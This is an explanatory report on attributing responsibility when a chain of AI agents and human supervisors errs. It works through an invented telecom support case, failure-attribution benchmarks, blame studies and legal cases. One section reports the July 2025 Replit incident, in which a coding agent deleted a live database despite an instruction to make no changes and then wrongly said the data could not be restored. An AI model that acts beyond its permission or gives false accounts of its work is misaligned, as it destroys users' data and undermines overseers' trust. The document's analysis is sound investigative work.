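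Asking a simulator to be more difficult didn't work well. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of its messages with polite phrases fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and its overall resemblance to people got worse. Training on real conversations may be more promising. Chang and colleagues' simulator made too few human mistakes before training. After they trained it on part of their data, the correlation between its results and real people's on different questions rose from about 0.4 to about 0.64.

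Zhou and colleagues also asked the participants whether the agent had succeeded, and compared their answers with the test's automatic check of the records. Participants judged 71% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Either judgment can be wrong, because some τ-bench tasks have known faults and the participants can't see every record. Ana might have been satisfied with a pack she didn't need, as long as her data worked. The company should measure both customer satisfaction and what happened to the account.

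The participants in both studies played customers by following written instructions. They had no money or travel plans at stake, so real customers may differ from simulators even more than the participants did. Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to remove conversations in which participants seemed careless, even though real customers are sometimes careless.

### From simulation to real customers

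Simulation is still the right place to start because it is cheap and harms nobody. In 2025, Barres and colleagues could run every task in their three exercises once for about $40. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then testing them with people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each field to see whether the agents' ranking stays the same. Ana's company should add a field trial with its own customers.

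| Stage | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Whether the agent fails in situations the testers thought of, and whether a repair works | How often real customers cause those situations, or how they react |
| Small study with real users | Whether people misread questions, and whether the main simulated results hold | Rates of rare errors, or behaviour with real money and over many weeks |
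| Monitored field trial | Effects on actual customers, charges and supervisors | That very rare harm won't happen, or that the next version will do as well |

An ordinary simulated customer probably wouldn't have revealed the weakness in Ana's case, because it doesn't misread its phone. Testers could expose the weakness by having the customer report that roaming is on when it is off. They should run the task many times, with more than one model as the customer, and include cases where the customer is right.

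The small study should use people who resemble the company's customers, including some who are older, less fluent or unfamiliar with phone settings. Each person could receive a phone with a fault and no hint about where the switch is. Thirty people might be enough to show that several look in the wrong menu, but not to estimate precisely how many customers would. The three-arm test of the supervisors also belongs at this stage, though it needs many more decisions.

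For the field trial, the company could send a random 5% of chats to the new system and the rest to its existing service. It should decide beforehand what would stop the trial, audit a sample of charges each week and refund the needless ones. The trial should run long enough to show whether Ben still catches errors after two months, which a single-session study can't measure.

Even a clean trial has limits. If the company finds no needless charges in 300 audited chats, the true rate could still be about 1%, since

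$$(1-0.01)^{300} \approx 0.05.$$

At 100,000 chats a year, that would be 1,000 customers in Ana's position. The company therefore needs to keep auditing after the trial and test again whenever it changes the model, the instructions or what Ben sees.

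## Tracing an error through the chain of people and AI

An audit can tell Ana's phone company how often it sells a needless roaming pack, but not why it sold one to her. When she complains about the €40, someone has to work backwards from the charge:

1. Preserve the trace before anyone changes the models, their instructions or Ana's account.
2. Rebuild what each participant could see and do at every step.
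3. Find the first departure from a sound course, judging each choice by what that participant knew at the time.
4. Ask what would have happened if a single step had been different.
5. Separate the causes from the ordinary conditions that also had to hold.

### What the trace must hold

Researchers have often studied failures using logs that contain only what the AI agents wrote. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, examined 184 failures logged this way and judged that developers could not reliably find the cause in at least 21% of them. Their own collection, TraceElephant, covers 220 failures and records everything the agent received at each step, what it produced and the raw results of its tools. It also includes the agents' instructions and the system's design. An AI investigator found the step that caused the failure 30% of the time with the full records, but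 17% of the time when the researchers removed the inputs and the system information.

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a trace that labels every step with its session, agent and position in the sequence, so that an investigator can follow each handover in order.

None of these fields records a person's approval. The traces in HAS-Bench come closer, because Wu and colleagues record what each participant, human or machine, observed and did. But a record of what the software sent to Ben's screen doesn't prove that he read it. The phone company should add its own records of Ben's reviews to the trace, as shown here for the invented case.

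| What to keep | In Ana's case | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Every message, with sender and time | Her statement that roaming is on | Where a false belief started |
| Everything each AI agent received | The chat and the database agent's reports | Whether it had evidence against her answer |
| Tool calls and their results | No call that reads her plan's terms | What nobody checked |
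| Versions of the models, instructions and software | Those running that day | Whether a rerun is a fair test |
| The approval screen as Ben saw it | A diagnosis, a product and a price | Whether he could have noticed the mistake |
| How long he looked, and what he opened | Eight seconds, nothing opened | How much he could have read |
| The choices he had | Approve or reject | Whether he could have asked Ana |
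| The true state of the phone and account | Roaming off, country covered, €40 charged | Which beliefs were false |

The true state of the phone will be the hardest to recover. The company never had a record of Ana's switch, so it has to ask her, and she may have changed the setting since.

### From the charge back to the switch

With these records, the investigator can lay out each participant's position.

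| Participant | What it had to go on | What it did | What else it could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A phone menu with the wrong switch | Said roaming was on | Send a screenshot |
| Orchestrator | Her answer, with no view of the phone | Proposed a paid pack | Ask for a screenshot, or have the database agent read her plan |
| Ben | A diagnosis, a product and a price | Approved | Refuse |
| Database agent | An approved order | Added the pack | Reject the order, if its instructions allowed that |

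Ana made the first false statement, but a phone company should expect some customers to misread a menu. The orchestrator had more reason to act differently, because it couldn't see the phone, was about to propose a charge, and had two easy ways to check. The process therefore first went wrong when the orchestrator decided to look for a paid fix without checking.

The investigator then imagines changing one step at a time. If Ana had reported that roaming was off, the orchestrator could have asked her to turn it on. If the orchestrator had checked the switch or the plan, it would have had no reason to propose a pack. If Ben had refused, the charge would not have gone through. The misreport, the missing check and the approval were each necessary for the €40 charge.

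Ben's approval was a cause of the charge, but little in the trace suggests that his haste was. If he had spent 40 seconds on the review, he would have seen the same diagnosis, product and price, and he would probably have approved them. If the company only made him review more slowly, it could easily sell the next customer a needless pack as well.

The company can test some of these alternatives by restarting the software from a saved point. A language model may respond differently each time, so a single rerun proves little. Suppose the orchestrator proposes a pack in 19 of 20 reruns with Ana's original answer, but in only 1 of 20 when she also sends a screenshot. That would be strong evidence that the missing check mattered. In tests by Chen and colleagues, an AI investigator that could rerun the system found the right step 33.3% of the time, compared with 30.3% from the full trace alone.

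The company can't get a fair result by testing Ben again with the same request, because he now knows about the complaint. It could instead show the original request to ten supervisors who haven't heard about the complaint. If nine of them approve it, the request is more likely to be the problem than Ben, and retraining him would achieve little.

Many other things also had to happen, such as Ana travelling abroad, the airport's wifi working, and the database agent carrying out the order. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a definition of causality that takes into account what is normal, since this affects what people call a cause. The database agent did what it does with every approved order, so it is more natural to call its action a condition than a cause. But this distinction depends on the purpose of the investigation. Ben cannot message Ana in any run, so this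 is normal too, yet it may be the first thing a designer should change.

### Putting numbers on responsibility

Causal responsibility is how far an action contributed to an outcome, leaving blame aside. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure it by asking how close the action came to being decisive. If an event is a cause of the outcome, its degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

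where $k$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that event. If it isn't a cause, its degree is 0. Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with an election. When a candidate wins 6–5, each of her voters has a degree of 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result. When she wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each has a degree of 1/6.

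In Ana's case, let $M$, $C$ and $A$ equal 1 if the misreport, the missing check and the approval occurred, and 0 otherwise. The needless charge is then

$$H = M \times C \times A.$$

Changing any one of the three to 0 is enough to prevent the charge, so each has $k = 0$ and a degree of responsibility of 1.

A Shapley division, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, splits responsibility into shares that add up to 1. Each event's share is the fraction of possible orders in which adding that event completes the harm. The three events can be added in six orders, and each event completes the harm in two of them, so each gets one third.

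Now suppose that either of two supervisors can release a charge, and that both Ben and a colleague approve Ana's pack. The equation becomes

$$H = M \times C \times \max(A_{\text{Ben}}, A_{\text{colleague}}).$$

Ben's refusal alone would no longer have prevented the charge. His approval matters only if his colleague's decision also changes, so $k = 1$ and his degree of responsibility is 1/2. The same is true of his colleague. In the Shapley division, Ben's approval completes the harm only when the misreport and the missing check come before it and his colleague's approval comes after it. This happens in two of the 24 possible orders, so his share is 1/12.

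| Event | Degree, one supervisor | Shapley share, one supervisor | Degree, two supervisors | Shapley share, two supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's misreport | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 5/12 |
| Missing check | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 5/12 |
| Ben's approval | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| Colleague's approval | – | – | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The results differ because a degree of responsibility depends on how many changes are needed to make one event decisive, whereas a Shapley share divides a fixed total among all the events. Degrees therefore don't have to add up to 1, and Ben's 1/2 doesn't mean half of the €40.

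A Shapley share also depends on how finely the investigator divides the events. The missing check could count as two omissions, since the orchestrator neither asked for a screenshot nor had anyone read the plan, and either step would have prevented the charge. With one supervisor, there would then be four necessary events, each with a share of one quarter. The orchestrator's total would rise from one third to one half, and Ben's share would fall to one quarter even though he had done nothing differently. All four events would still have a degree of 1.

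The order of the approvals can also change the degree of responsibility. Suppose that Ben's approval released the pack and his colleague approved it a minute later. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits first. Because Suzy's rock broke the bottle, Billy's degree is 0, even though his would have broken it if she had missed. The colleague's degree is also 0, because the late approval played no part in the charge. An investigator without exact times could easily set it at 1/2.

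Neither measure determines blame, partly because neither accounts for what the participants knew. Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame, which averages an action's degree of responsibility over the situations the participant thought possible before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each thought all ten were equally likely to have it, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

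If Ben reasonably thought that 5% of requests like Ana's were needless, and that his approval would be decisive in those cases, his degree of blame would be 0.05. If he should have asked for the plan's terms, and so should have known that she didn't need the pack, his degree of blame would be close to 1. The calculation can't determine which belief to use, because that depends on the duties of his job. The definitions also leave out a person's intentions and the alternatives they had.

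### When one action changes the next

The equation for $H$ treats the events as if an investigator could change each one without affecting the others. In a real conversation, an early change affects what later participants see. If Ana had given a different answer, the orchestrator might have asked another question, and Ben might never have received a request.

*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies responsibility in settings like this. It uses the Dec-POMDP, a model in which each participant acts on its own partial observations. Barres and colleagues used the same kind of model for telecom support. To test Ana's answer in such a model, the investigator changes it and lets everyone else respond to what they would then have observed. Later actions can therefore change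 too, even though the investigator is testing only Ana's answer.

Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that a measure of responsibility should account for how many causes a participant took part in, and whether the participant could manipulate its own degree of responsibility. Suppose the orchestrator sends two separate requests for the same pack, either of which would have led to the €40 charge. Neither request is decisive by itself, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If the company scored the orchestrator by its most responsible action, the orchestrator could halve its score by making the same mistake twice.

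In one set of simulations, different definitions of causality led to substantially different assignments of responsibility. An investigator should therefore choose the definition before seeing whom it favours.

Long runs are also harder to trace because the number of possible histories grows quickly. Two options at each of 20 steps give more than a million. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples promising branches, to look for causes without trying every history. Someone can work through Ana's short case by hand, but an investigator of a coding session with hundreds of steps would need a method like this.

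These methods explain a single outcome. The company may also want to know how much Ben generally contributes to decisions that he makes with the orchestrator's advice. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, approach this with information theory. In a simple case, the person's share is

$$\frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)},$$

where $Z$ is the final decision, $Y$ is the automation's recommendation, and $H$ now stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The top line is the uncertainty about the decision that remains once someone knows the recommendation.

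Suppose the orchestrator recommends selling a pack in half of all requests and refusing in the other half. If Ben always follows the recommendation, it completely predicts his decision, so his share is 0. If he departs from 2% of recommendations of each kind, his share is about 14%, and at 10% it is about 47%. A person can therefore make the final decision on every request and still contribute very little to the results.

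On this measure, however, a careful supervisor who checks everything and finds that the orchestrator is always right scores 0, the same as one who approves without looking. A supervisor who decides by tossing a coin scores 100%. The company therefore needs to know how common Ben's departures are and whether they were correct. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), which demonstrates the model, presents itself as an initial step and calls for work on more complex automation and interaction. The measure is also an average over many requests, so it can't determine Ben's part in Ana's charge.

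### Can software find the error?

Reading traces is slow. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts took about 84 hours in total to examine 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each run in this collection, called Who&When, the experts named the agent at fault and the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their first judgements, and the experts settled their disagreements by discussion.

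The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o. The best method for identifying the agent at fault was right 53.5% of the time, and a different method was best for finding the step where the error occurred, at 14.2%. Showing the model the whole log at once helped it identify the agent, while going through the log step by step helped it locate the error. Accuracy fell as logs got longer.

A tool that often misidentifies the step responsible for a failure can still be useful across many runs. On the logs from Magentic-One, all three methods that Zhang and colleagues tested correctly identified the agent responsible for the most failures. A company could use such a tool to decide which part of its system to inspect first, and have a person investigate individual complaints like Ana's.

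Newer methods do considerably better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first has a language model link each step to the earlier steps whose information it used. The software then flags suspicious steps and follows their effects through the run. Finally, a model chooses the step whose correction would most plausibly have rescued the task. In one example, an agent retrieved a table of films and another agent left out *Demon Slayer* when comparing two rankings, so the final answer was five shared films instead of six. DeFA traced the wrong total to the comparison, where the agent had the information but used it incorrectly.

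With the model GLM-5.2, DeFA identified the right agent in 72.3% of the Who&When runs and the exact step in 52.7%. On the hand-crafted part of that collection, which has the longer logs, an earlier method, *FALAT* (2026), identified the agent in 73.0% of runs but the step in only 29.1%. On the algorithm-generated part, it identified the agent in 68.0% and the step in 46.0%. DeFA's results are among the highest published, but it still misses the exact step in nearly half the runs.

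On 300 text runs from a larger collection, Who&When Pro, DeFA found the exact step 80.3% of the time. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, Who&When Pro was built by inserting one error into successful runs and keeping the runs that then failed. Each failure therefore has a clear cause, which real failures often lack, so the score may overstate how well DeFA would trace real errors. Even simply showing a model the whole log found the exact step in 68% to 72% of these runs, compared with 15% to 18% in the original collection.

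There may be no single correct answer. Zhang and colleagues' definition, if applied to people as well as AI agents, would make Ana's misreport the decisive error, because it came first and correcting it would have prevented the charge. Chen and colleagues instead look for when failure became inevitable. If a later participant had the job of catching a mistake, they attribute the failure to the missed check. Under that rule, the decisive step is Ben's approval if his job included reviewing the diagnosis, or the orchestrator's failure to check if Ben was responsible only for the price. An accuracy score therefore partly measures agreement with the chosen definition.

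*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that some recent work allows several defensible attributions for one failure. This approach would suit Ana's case better, because a company that names only one culprit may fix only one of the three necessary steps.

The company also needs a vocabulary for recurring errors. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a catalogue of 14 types of failure developed from traces of seven popular multi-agent frameworks. The types concern how developers set up the system, how the agents work together and how they check the result. They include failing to ask for clarification and checking work incompletely, so MAST can describe much of what the orchestrator did wrong. However, the catalogue covers autonomous runs and has no types for Ana's misreport or Ben's approval.

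*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) offers categories for the human side. One is unclear provenance, where a person can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it, which describes Ben's screen well. Another is a failed handoff, where someone recognises a problem but an attempt to return control to a person fails.

### Where the real people are missing

Almost all of this evidence comes from benchmark tasks, as the main collections of annotated failures show.

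| Collection | Failed runs | Where they come from | Role of people during the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | Research questions | None |
| TraceElephant | 220 | Research questions and software repairs | None |
| Correct-Error | 2,226 | Question-answering tests | None |
| Who&When Pro | 12,326 | Successful benchmark runs with an inserted error | None described |
| TrajErrBench | 486 | 400 customer service runs, 86 software repairs | Simulated customers in the 400 |

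*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) uses Correct-Error as one of its datasets. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) introduces TrajErrBench, whose customer service runs come from *τ²-Bench* and are the closest to Ana's. The researchers found that critical errors often occurred in the middle or later part of a run, after the agent had gathered a lot of information. In 60.7% of the customer service failures, the agent went wrong while reasoning. But a language model played the customer, so these runs can't show how often a failure starts with a real person's mistake.

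None of the published descriptions of these 15,442 runs mentions a real customer or supervisor taking part. The automated methods may therefore work less well on a trace that includes Ana's vague descriptions or Ben's silent eight seconds. They may also attribute too many errors to people, or leave people out as possible causes, and these benchmarks can't test for this.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) surveyed people about whether they had experienced particular failures, how serious the failures were and how easy they were to notice. Their answers can help a company decide what to look for, but people can't report errors they never noticed, and their memories don't include the agent's inputs.

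Collections of failed runs also leave out tasks that succeeded despite poor cooperation. In *RealCLI* (2026), a test of agents that work through a computer's command line, 91.0% of successful interactive runs failed at least one check on how the agent worked with the user. The phone company should trace a sample of these successes too, because the same lapse may cause harm next time.

### The deleted Replit database

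An incident from July 2025 shows how much information an investigator would need beyond a public account. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an AI coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. According to his posts on X, it then deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

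The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

In the terms of *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, the deletion was a boundary violation because the agent went beyond what the user had delegated. At least two things were necessary for the deletion: the agent had to issue the destructive command, and the system had to let it reach live data. Each was necessary, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. Lemkin then tested the agent's claim about restoring the data, which kept a second error from making the loss permanent.

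The posts and the company's replies don't show whether the instruction to stop was still in the text the agent received when it issued the command, what other instructions it had about live data, or exactly what Lemkin could see on his screen beforehand. The agent wrote afterwards that it had panicked, but a language model's explanation is not a record of what produced the command. Without the original input, an investigator can't tell whether the agent had lost the instruction or had received it and acted against it. Better memory might fix only the first problem, whereas separating the databases would have protected the live data in either case.

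## Deciding who answers for an error

Ana's misreport, the orchestrator's missing check and Ben's approval were each necessary for the €40 charge. The phone company can't decide from this alone whether to refund Ana, whether to criticise Ben, or who should explain to Ana what happened. Those decisions involve other kinds of responsibility, and the company can make most of them before anything goes wrong.

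### Four meanings of responsibility

The word "responsible" has at least four meanings that matter after an error. Here they are for Ben, in the invented case.

| Sense | What it means | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | How far an action contributed to the outcome | His approval was necessary for the charge |
| Blame | Whether someone deserves criticism, given what they knew and could have done | Little, because the request hid the mistake and he couldn't ask Ana |
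| Legal liability | Whether the law can make someone pay, or punish them | Probably none towards Ana, whose contract is with the company |
| Accountability | The duty to explain an outcome and bear its consequences | Only for his own review, unless the company has given him wider duties |

A person or company can have one kind of responsibility without the others. The Shapley division gave Ben's approval a third of the causal responsibility, but he doesn't owe Ana €13.33. The company may owe her a refund even if none of its staff deserves criticism. A manager may have to explain a charge that she knew nothing about.

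The orchestrator can have a lot of causal responsibility, but it can't pay Ana back or lose its job. If the company tells her that the AI made the mistake, that may be true without answering her complaint.

### Does AI leave nobody responsible?

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes no one can fairly be held responsible for a machine's error. People are normally responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns may behave in ways its maker and operator could not have foreseen. It would then be unfair to blame them, and the machine can't be held responsible either.

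The argument is weaker in Ana's case than it first appears. Anyone who has worked in phone support could have predicted that some customers would misread a menu, and that a program that treated what they said as correct would sell some of them things they didn't need, even if nobody at the company could have predicted the orchestrator's exact message to her.

In a 1980 article on public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands: when many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. This problem arises even without learning machines. At Ana's company, one team might have written the orchestrator's instructions, another designed Ben's screen and a third set his targets, while an outside developer trained the language model. Each could truthfully say that its own work alone would not have produced the charge.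 Thompson argued that individual officials should still be judged by what each of them had contributed.

Madeleine Clare Elish was more concerned about the wrong person being blamed. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared people who work with automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. They take the blame for failures they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447. Ben would be another example if the company disciplined him without changing his screen.

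*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for people to keep enough control over a system to be responsible. Under the *tracking* condition, the system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Under the *tracing* condition, at least one person involved in its design or use has to understand what it can do and accept responsibility for its effects.

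Assuming the company didn't want to sell needless packs, Ana's case fails the tracking condition because the orchestrator's proposal didn't account for what her plan covered. It meets the tracing condition only if someone at the company understood that the orchestrator accepted customers' reports without checking them and that Ben couldn't tell. If nobody did, the company lacked meaningful control even though a person approved every charge.

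Other philosophers reply that there is no gap. Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that any gap would come from people's choices about how to develop the technology and assign responsibility for it. The company chose to use the orchestrator, knew it could make mistakes and earned money from the packs it sold, so it can reasonably answer for those mistakes even if it did not foresee each one.

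This reply works well for liability and accountability, which laws and contracts can assign to someone who did nothing wrong, but less well for blame. If everyone had taken reasonable care and nobody had seen that kind of error before, perhaps nobody deserved criticism. The same can be true when a carefully made brake fails, and the driver can still get compensation. For someone in Ana's position, having nobody to blame matters much less than having nobody who must pay compensation.

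### Whom do people blame?

Jurors, managers and customers usually assign blame without consulting these theories. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about a car that killed a pedestrian while a person and a machine shared control. One drove, and the other could step in. Participants rated how much each was to blame for the death and how much each had caused it, on scales from 0 to 100.

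When only one of the two made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that one, whether person or machine. But when the driver made a mistake and the other failed to correct it, the person's ratings were about 17 points higher than the machine's in the first experiment (786 participants). A machine that drove into the pedestrian was rated 57 on average if a person had failed to correct it and 68 if another machine had, although its own mistake was the same. Ben's position is similar, since he failed to catch the orchestrator's mistake.

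However, the effect may be quite small. When the researchers repeated the test with realistic newspaper articles and a representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the difference was only 2.6 points. The researchers worry that juries will treat manufacturers too leniently, but this result only weakly supports that concern.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) used stories about AI agents in which one party gave an instruction and the other hacked into bank accounts. The instruction was either to make money by hacking or just to make money, which left the other party to choose the method. Between 54 and 82 people rated each version.

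| What happened | Blame on the person | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The person ordered the hacking and the AI did it | 87 | 47 |
| The person asked for money and the AI chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI ordered the hacking and the person did it | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asked for money and the person chose hacking | 94 | 26 |

When either the person or the AI chose the crime alone, that party received most of the blame. When one ordered the crime and the other carried it out, participants blamed the person more in either role. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to refuse an order.

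Blame also depended on who else was in the story. When the story included a developer who had skipped security tests, participants blamed the user less but judged the AI about the same. Blame on a user who had only asked for money also fell, from 50 to 28, when the story described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned and a tool that acted, even though the user's actions were the same. If this result holds up, a company could make its staff look less blameworthy by describing its software as several agents. But the two figures come from separate experiments, and participants in the second were about eight years older on average, so the comparison is weaker than one with random assignment.

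People may also take more responsibility when their partner is an AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 people in total. Participants read about a two-member bank team that made an error in handling loans, with nothing to indicate which member was at fault. They then divided responsibility between a human employee and the other member.

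Participants assigned the employee 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the other member was an AI than when it was a person. This happened even when they imagined being the employee. In the first experiment, they gave themselves 48 points with an AI partner and 41 with a human one. Participants saw the AI as less autonomous, which statistically accounted for part of the difference. The researchers had not registered their plans in advance, and all four experiments used bank loans.

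People may also blame customers. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants who watched an AI misbehave often blamed the person using it for not understanding its limits, while some blamed its programmer. Some people would presumably blame Ana for not knowing where to find the switch.

### Managers who review an "AI employee"

In MIT IDE's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, a manager says that when there is an error, people at the organisation ask why Kevin, an AI agent, made a mistake. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether thinking of AI this way affects how managers check its work.

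The researchers surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, 23% of whom said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. About a week later, managers had 20 minutes to review five documents that contained deliberate errors. The researchers randomly assigned managers to be told that the drafts came from an AI tool they had used, an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex. Every group reviewed the same documents. The analysis included 813 managers.

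Across all these managers, the label made no statistically significant difference to the main results. The effects appeared only among managers whose organisations already had AI agents on their charts. Each figure for "AI employee" below is the average for "AI tool" plus the estimated effect.

| Result among these managers | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the review, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
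| Asked for another reviewer when doing so could cost them money | 50% | 72% |
| Share of accountability they gave themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Share of accountability they gave the AI | 19% | 27% |

The accuracy score, which combines the share of errors a manager found with the share of the problems she marked that were real, fell by about 16%. The human label produced no similar drop, so the effect doesn't seem to come from the word "employee" alone.

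Summaries of the study can make this result sound broader than it is. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) describes a study of more than 1,200 managers in which the AI employee label led them to find 18% fewer errors. If the 23% share also held in the experiment, the effect comes from about 190 people divided among three groups. There is also only weak evidence that the shifts in accountability differed from those among other managers, since the difference was significant only at the 10% level.

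The descriptions differed in more than the job title. Managers in the tool group read that they had recently started using the tool and had used it to draft the documents themselves. Those in the AI employee group read that ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months and had written the drafts. The AI employee group may have checked less because six months on the team suggested a good record, or because they hadn't produced the drafts themselves.

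In HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles said that managers who asked for another reviewer were "kicking it down the road". The experiment also suggests a more favourable reading. It rewarded managers for asking if they had missed more than half the errors and penalised them for asking if they had caught most of them. Among managers with AI agents on their charts, those in the AI employee group more often made the right choice about whether to ask than those in the tool group. They had checked less well, but many of them were right to ask for another reviewer.

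These managers assigned more accountability to the AI, while participants in the bank experiments assigned more responsibility to the person. The results are compatible because Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human one, while Wiles and colleagues compared two descriptions of the same AI. Both results could apply to Ben if his company called the orchestrator a colleague. He might feel less accountable for its requests, and outsiders might still hold him responsible when one went wrong.

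Wiles recommends that each AI agent have a human owner who answers for its mistakes. That may well help, but the experiment didn't test it, because it had no group with a named owner.

### What the law has decided

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses whether people can repay a loan. A system's provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on its output), interpret the output, reject or reverse it, and stop the system.

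Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. It has to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and support them. It also has to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. A company that builds its own system on someone else's language model can be both provider and deployer.

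Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

A support chat that sells roaming packs probably isn't high-risk, so these articles may never apply to Ana's company. They still offer a useful standard, which Ben's approval gate probably wouldn't meet. He could reject the orchestrator's proposal, but he couldn't tell from his screen why it was weak. The articles also don't determine who compensates a customer after an error.

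A Canadian case dealt with who answers for a chatbot's error. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot, customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after they had travelled. According to another page on the airline's website, Air Canada didn't accept applications after travel, and it refused to refund the difference in fare.

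In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on and are harmed by. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the site against another.

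The decision leaves several questions open. The airline lost because it had not taken reasonable care, so a company that tested its chatbot thoroughly might win. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so the tribunal didn't decide whether such terms could protect a company. The airline gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and the software's supplier, if there was one, wasn't part of the case.

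Business Law Today points out that the decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada did not come from a court. Barry Sookman's legal commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step, because earlier cases had already dealt with companies' liability for pre-programmed tools.

Ana could make a similar argument. The company offered her a paid pack when its records would have shown that her plan covered the country, and she had no obvious reason to doubt the offer. But unlike Moffatt, she had given the company false information. A tribunal would probably have to ask whether a careful company would have checked her answer or her plan before charging her.

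In the best-known criminal case, the defendant was a person employed to supervise a machine. In March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel as the safety driver. A county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber in 2019, but a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

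The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't determine legal liability, had reported on the crash in 2019. It found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its safety drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. The car's software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian.

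Vasquez's plea ended her criminal case without a trial, so no jury compared her conduct with Uber's. The decision not to charge the company doesn't show that it had acted safely. Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family. The case partly fits Elish's idea, since the only person convicted was the one nearest to the machine, despite the company's failings. But Vasquez could see the road and use the brake, so she had far more control than Ben had over Ana's charge.

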